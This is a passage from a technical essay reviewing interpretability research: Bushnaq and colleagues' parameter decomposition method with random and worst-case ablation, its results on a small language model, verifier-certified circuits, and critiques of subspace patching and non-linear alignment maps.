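Each piece in the sum is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activation points along the direction $V_c^l$ and writes a proportional amount in the direction $U_c^l$. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can handle features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta^l$ is whatever the pieces miss. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an earlier method whose components were each as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*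 (2025) criticised the memory this took and introduced a method that needs less, which VPD builds on.

A separate network reads the model's activations and gives every piece a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. VPD then multiplies each piece by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\, r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

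A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r$. The remainder always has an importance of 0. If $W'(r)$ stands for the resulting weights, the damage to the model's output over $B$ texts is

$$\mathcal L_{recon}(r) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\; f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The random loss $\mathcal L_{random}$ draws each $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The adversarial loss uses the most harmful values that a search can find:

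$$\mathcal L_{adv} = \max_r\, \mathcal L_{recon}(r).$$

A decomposition that marked every piece as important would pass both tests, because they would have nothing to remove. VPD therefore penalises importance. If $s_c$ is the sum of $|g|^p$ for piece $c$ over all $N$ token positions in a batch, the penalties are

$$\mathcal L_{min} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal L_{freq} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

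The frequency penalty encourages VPD to divide a piece that does two unrelated jobs. A piece that is important at 500 of 1,000 positions adds about 4.5 to $\mathcal L_{freq}$, while two pieces that are each important at 250 positions add about 4.0. The full objective is

$$0.5\,\mathcal L_{adv} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{random} + 0.0002\,\mathcal L_{min} + 0.0001\,\mathcal L_{freq} + 10^7\,\mathcal L_\Delta,$$

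where $\mathcal L_\Delta$ is the mean squared size of the remainder.

### Random and worst-case removal

Suppose piece A raises a logit by 1 and piece B lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so if the test removed all the unimportant pieces together, VPD could mark both as unimportant. Removing only A lowers the logit by 1, and removing only B raises it by 1, so under worst-case removal VPD has to mark both as important.

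In principle, random removals would also reveal such a pair, because they would sometimes remove more of A than of B. But they almost never hit the worst case, just as random noise on an image almost never does. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial loss and changed nothing else, its predictions were much worse, especially at small values of $r$, where nearly all of every unimportant piece is removed.

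VPD treats duplicates differently. If two pieces carry the same signal and either is enough, like units A and B in the three-unit example, the worst removal takes out both, so VPD has to mark at least one as important. Once one is marked, the output survives any removal of the other, and the penalties favour leaving the other unmarked. The pieces marked important are then sufficient for the output, though not all of them are necessary, and the choice between the two copies may be arbitrary.

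### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and split 24 of its matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of the pieces stayed in use, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at each token.

The original model's prediction loss on new text was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.72 with every piece at full strength and only the remainder missing, to 2.84 under random removals, and to 2.94 when the researchers removed every piece with an importance of zero. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

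Worst-case removals did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the two longest searches made the model confidently wrong, even though they could weaken only what VPD had marked as less than fully important.

For a given number of active parts, VPD reproduced the multilayer perceptrons with less loss than ordinary transcoders did. That comparison favours VPD because it was trained on the model's final output, while each transcoder was trained on activations inside the model. When transcoders were also trained on the final output, some raised the loss less than VPD did under the conditions they were trained for (0.23 compared with 0.42). But transcoders trained on clean activations raised it by 2.9 to 3.5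 when they received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition.

To score readability, the researchers showed another language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't belong. The pieces scored higher than the features of transcoders trained on the final output and about as well as those of ordinary transcoders, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Requiring pieces to survive worst-case removal did not make them clearly more readable than features found without that requirement.

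Larger dictionaries often split one general feature into several narrow ones. VPD seems to avoid this, since it used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces at both half and four times its normal capacity. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

VPD was much less consistent between runs. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and looked for each piece's closest match in another run.

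| What they compared between runs | Average cosine similarity of the closest match |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions ($U$) | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions ($V$) | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35–0.44 |
| Ordinary transcoders | 0.61–0.81 |

Whole pieces match less well because both directions have to agree. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If a network does have many, surviving ablation rules out some choices of parts but leaves more than one.

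The low similarity also weakens another result on splitting. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of features for one kind of transcoder. A match required a similarity above 0.5, so many of VPD's pieces may have had no match.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and looked for the ones needed for this prediction, once with random and worst-case removals and once by removing everything unimportant. The table shows the probability of "her" when they tested each set.

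| How they chose the set | Pieces | All others removed | Random removal | Worst removal found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random and worst-case removals | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| By removing everything else | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they give it a higher probability than the intact model does, which suggests that they leave out whatever makes the model less certain. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress pathways that would predict something else.

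They think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, which rarely tests for worst-case removals. That is plausible, but the difference in size partly reflects their settings, because they penalised importance about eleven times as heavily when they found the smaller set. When the task was closing an angle bracket, the penalties differed only by a factor of two, yet the sets contained 158 and 14 pieces. Even the 150 pieces found in the "her" example are incomplete, since a search of only four steps lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443.

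The researchers also hand-edited one piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", changing its write direction so that the model would continue with "o". They picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples achieved the change with fewer side effects.

### Combining explanations

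Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain a whole network by combining explanations of single inputs. They show how this could go wrong with a decomposition that explains nothing because it is just a lookup table. For each training input $x$, it has a piece that makes the network give the right output on $x$ and is marked as important only there. One more piece makes them all sum to the real weights. Removing all the unimportant pieces leaves every answer intact. The decomposition fails under VPD, which also allows removing only some of them, because the remaining pieces made for other inputs can change the answer.

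Let $S_1$ be the set of pieces that are important on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set for $x_2$. If the output survives every removal of unimportant pieces, then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2).$$

This holds because any piece in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ is unimportant on $x_1$, so leaving it on should make no difference. A researcher can then merge the two explanations without making either wrong.

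The argument is sound, but it only requires the output to survive removals that leave the pieces needed for some collection of real inputs. These are a tiny share of all possible removals. Researchers could test this directly by running the model on one text with the pieces important for other texts switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future searches could focus on a similar set of removals.

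### How much robustness is enough?

Requiring full robustness can rule out a good decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network in superposition, which stores more circuits than it has neurons and uses only a few at a time. Each idle circuit adds a little interference. Suppose 100 idle circuits each change a logit by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Their effects cancel, and randomly removing part of each circuit typically shifts the logit by only 0.3. But an adversary who removes the 50 that lower the logit raises it by 5. To survive this, the decomposition would have to mark idle circuits as important, although the network is hardly using them.

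To avoid this in testing, the researchers have the search apply the same removals to every text in a batch. Interference from an idle circuit should vary from text to text, so removals tuned to one text should have little effect on the others. But a systematic flaw in the decomposition should affect many texts at once.

They have no firm answer to how much robustness to require, but suggest first deciding which removals someone would actually make, and on which inputs. For example, a researcher who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology needs its answers on other subjects to survive the removal of the parts it uses for biology. Robustness therefore depends on the purpose, just as stability depends on the set of changes considered.

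If they are right, the number of search steps is a poor standard because it measures the adversary's effort, not the kind of removal. The collapse after 160 steps could come from finely tuned interference or a systematic flaw. The researchers could test this by applying the removals found on one batch to new texts. If the damage persisted, a systematic flaw would be the more likely cause.

### Circuits with guarantees

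A search can find a removal that breaks a model's output, but it cannot prove that none exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to provide such proofs for circuits in small image networks, treating single neurons or filters as the parts. Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier, to bound the errors of a sparse autoencoder.

Let $f_G$ be the whole network and $f_C$ the network when everything outside circuit $C$ has the fixed activations $\alpha$. They certify two properties. A circuit is input-robust if

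$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every image $z$ within a set distance of the chosen images, where $\delta$ is the tolerated error. In their tests of this property, $\alpha$ was zero. A circuit is patching-robust if

$$\lVert f_C(x_j \mid \alpha) - f_G(x_j) \rVert \le \delta$$

for each chosen image $x_j$ and every $\alpha$ that the rest of the network could produce on some image in a given region. To check either property, they join the network and its circuit into one larger network and have the verifier bound the difference between the outputs.

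They built circuits by removing parts one at a time as long as the circuit stayed faithful. They judged faithfulness either by sampling images or by proof, then used the verifier to test the circuits judged by sampling.

| Images | Average parts, sampled | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Average parts, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
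| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

Most sampled circuits failed, but the certified ones had at most about three more parts on average. Patching gave similar results. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful for every activation in the permitted range, and the certified circuits were about the same size. On the digits, the certified circuits were smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero ablation. So a circuit that survives one arbitrary ablation value can be larger and less reliable than one that survives a range of realistic values.

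Certification took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit on average, while sampling took less than a second. The guarantees cover only the chosen images and regions, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a faithful circuit need not be unique, even if it has no superfluous parts. In their toy network, six parts compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six parts with this operation, and everything cancels except $x_2$. The part that computes $x_2$ gives the right output on its own, and so does a part that computes $x_1$ combined with one that computes $x_1 \oplus x_2$. These two circuits share no parts, and neither works if it loses a part.

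VPD's rule instead requires counting every part except the constant 0 as important. Adding an $x_1$ part to the one-part circuit breaks it, so neither small circuit survives every removal of the other parts. Counting nearly all the parts describes the network more completely, but it includes two pairs that only cancel each other out. Including such pairs may also help explain why the princess example needed so many pieces.

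Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which is what Bushnaq and colleagues need for combining explanations. Hadad and colleagues prove that certifying both properties makes the test monotonic if the patching region contains the input region and the activations that different parts can take can occur in any combination. Removing parts one at a time then leads to a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed without failing the test.

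### When an intervention creates the effect

Whether researchers search or prove, they treat a change in the output as evidence of what the network normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead in subspace patching, which replaces an activation along only one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations for two inputs, the patched activation for input B is

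$$a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\, v.$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first of which differs between inputs A and B but is not used by later layers, while the second is used by later layers but is zero for both inputs. Let $a_A$ be (4, 0) and $a_B$ be (0, 0). Patching A's component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ into B gives (2, 2), and the nonzero second coordinate can now change the output. The diagonal direction therefore appears to carry the signal, although in the unpatched network neither coordinate carries the difference between the inputs to the output.

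Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model on the task with Mary and John. Patching it made one multilayer perceptron seem to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that did carry the position in the same task, and confirmed it by tracing the mechanism. They therefore want evidence beyond a patch's effect on the output, but do not reject subspace patching.

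A defender of subspace patching could reply that the diagonal direction carries a real signal, which another direction normally cancels. In the example, the activation (4, 0) has equal components along the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and their effects on the second coordinate cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent. But they expect to find such a pair of directions in almost every multilayer perceptron that lies between two parts that communicate a feature, and they think it implausible that all these layers contain real signals that exactly cancel.

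Worst-case ablation reduces this problem without eliminating it. If VPD split the weights into two such cancelling pieces, removing one would leave the other's effect uncancelled, so VPD would have to mark both as important. The penalties would then favour a split without the pair. However, worst-case removals can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and these can activate dormant pathways. VPD may mark a piece as important only because removing it, together with others, would activate such a pathway.

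The illusion also weakens the evidence from the emoticon edit. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit to a rank-one part of a weight matrix can change a model's recall of a fact by activating a dormant pathway, even if the matrix does not store the fact. So the success of the emoticon edit does not prove that the edited piece normally determines how the model completes emoticons.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

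In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection to using interventions to show which algorithm a network implements. In such an experiment, a researcher chooses an invertible map $\phi$, applies it to an activation $h$, and lets some of the resulting coordinates stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values on another input and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to get a new activation. If the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm, this counts as evidence that the network implements that algorithm.

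Researchers usually require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this limit, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, some map will fit any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input gives a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables, and select an activation that produces the required output. In practice, they found maps that matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary and John task with 100% accuracy. These models had learned nothing, so the match came from the maps. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map may still be evidence about the network.

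VPD has no such map, because its pieces are linear and add up to the model's real weights. But the network that assigns importance is very flexible. It has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model, and unlike the language model it can read later tokens in the text. It could therefore recognise each input and switch on whichever pieces happened to give the right answer, as in the lookup table. So the objection applies to any method that tests only what remains after removing everything unimportant. Worst-case ablation is a good defence, because pieces invented for other inputs would disrupt the answer, but its strength depends on how well the search finds the worst case.

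The defence also depends on the pieces being linear. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls this assumption parameter linearity, and treats whether it holds in networks larger than toy models as an open empirical question. A sparse decomposition that survived much stronger searches would be evidence for the assumption, because a split that did not follow the network's own mechanisms should fail under some ablation. VPD's decomposition does not yet provide that evidence, because it collapses after 160 steps.
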